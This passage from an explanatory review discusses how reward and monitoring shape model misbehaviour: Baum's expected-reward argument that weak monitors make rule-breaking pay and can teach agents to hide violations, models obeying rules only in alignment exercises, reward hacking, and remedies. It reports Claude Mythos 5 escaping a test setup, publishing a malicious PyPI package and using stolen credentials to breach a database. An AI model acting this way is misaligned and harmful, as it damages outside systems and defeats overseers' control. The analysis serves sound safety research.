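Suppose success is worth 10 points, the penalty is 20, and the agent succeeds 90% of the time if it breaks the rule and 50% if it doesn't. Breaking the rule earns more on average if the monitor detects fewer than 20% of violations. With a detection rate of 30%, breaking the rule earns 3 points on average and respecting it earns 5, so training favours respecting it. If the agent then learns to hide its violations and the detection rate falls to 10%, breaking the rule earns 7 points. More training has made the agent less safe, which is one of Baum's main conclusions. On a task that the agent can't do without breaking the rule, $q_r$ is 0, and breaking it earns more at any detection rate below 45%.

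Baum argues that under such incentives, training can favour models that treat safety rules as obstacles instead of as evidence about what the developers want. Even if the reward never evaluates a model's reasoning, training can also favour *motivated reasoning*, in which the model finds reasons to conclude that a violation is acceptable. Alignment training may not help enough, because a model that can distinguish alignment exercises from real tasks can learn to follow the rules only in the exercises.

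This is an argument about which policy earns the most reward. Turner's objection applies, since training strengthens only behaviour that occurs, and a model might never try the violation that would earn more reward. A monitor that detects most violations can also reverse the incentive, as the example shows. Baum accepts that better monitors can help but thinks they lead to a dangerous contest between monitor and model.

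After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic could search its training records for incentives of this kind. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious of four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote throughout that it was in a simulation. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to judge that the systems were real.

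The biased reasoning that Anthropic found in reinforcement learning runs closely resembles the motivated reasoning that Baum describes, but Anthropic found no single root cause for it. Its rate did not rise over training, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it. The rate would also stay constant if the models already had the habit and the reward did nothing to discourage it. When Anthropic added more environments designed to teach aligned behaviour, biased reasoning fell on a separate test. The evidence therefore counts against the simple explanation that a wrong reward taught the habit, but the reward may still have contributed.

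### Whether a correct reward would be enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the strongest general case for treating reward as central. It proposes that maximising reward in a sufficiently rich environment is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence, including perception, language, social skill and generalisation. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, for example, would have to learn to recognise dirty dishes, handle them and perhaps persuade children to make less mess, without needing a separate objective for each ability.

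The hypothesis concerns what an agent can learn to do. It doesn't imply that the reward will match what a designer wants, and a robot that persuades children to make less mess might do so in ways their parents would hate. If the hypothesis is true, the choice of reward matters more, because so much else would follow from the reward. The hypothesis also suggests a reply to the CoinRun result. On this view, a correct reward is enough when the environment is rich, and the agent failed because its training levels were too uniform. It learned the right goal once the levels were more varied.

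This reply works for CoinRun, where a designer can move the coin, but less well for reward-seeking. Adding more varied tasks separates two goals only if the agent earns different rewards for pursuing them. If a correct grader scores every training task, the agent earns the same reward for following the grader as for following the developer, however varied the tasks are. The two policies may behave differently only after training, when no grader is present. Højmark and colleagues therefore argue that even a perfect grader would not settle how a model behaves when grading is absent or no longer has any effect.

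Doina Precup, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, has since helped to develop a different objection. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) observes that the theory usually assumes the agent's current state contains everything relevant to the future, which lets us treat learning as only maximising reward. Agents built on neural networks have to construct their own states from what they observe, and those states may never contain everything relevant. The paper calls for more attention to how agents construct them. This could matter in CoinRun, where an agent can't pursue the coin separately from the far wall if its internal description of the level doesn't distinguish them.

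### Where correcting the reward helps most

Misbehaviour does not always require a mismatch between the reward and the intended task. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, and GPT-4o-mini cheated more after imitating only honest programs. Nor is a mismatch sufficient, since models can miss a flaw in the reward, and the training prompt can change how far the damage spreads when they do exploit it. But if training rewards the misbehaviour, as it did most clearly with Hacker-Opus, correcting the reward should come first, because further training will otherwise keep strengthening the behaviour and counteract every other remedy.

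The qualification matters because the most effective repair in several of these experiments was something other than correcting the reward. Moving the coin fixed the CoinRun agent. Warnings from honest teammates cut cheating in Vaid's teams. Environments that taught aligned behaviour reduced biased reasoning in Claude. In those cases, a developer who checked the reward instead would have found little to correct, or would have corrected something that wasn't driving the behaviour.

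Correcting rewards is also difficult because someone has to find the loopholes. Inoculation prompting appeals to developers partly because it doesn't require them to block every exploit, though it leaves in place a reward for cheating. Anthropic has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misbehaviour and is also expanding its alignment training.

No experiment has yet compared repairing the rewards, varying the tasks, changing the prompts and adding alignment training on equal budgets. A fair test would apply each remedy to the same model and the same set of exploitable environments, then measure misbehaviour in situations unlike any of the training environments. Until someone runs that test, the claim that repairing the rewards is generally the best remedy remains a reasonable guess.
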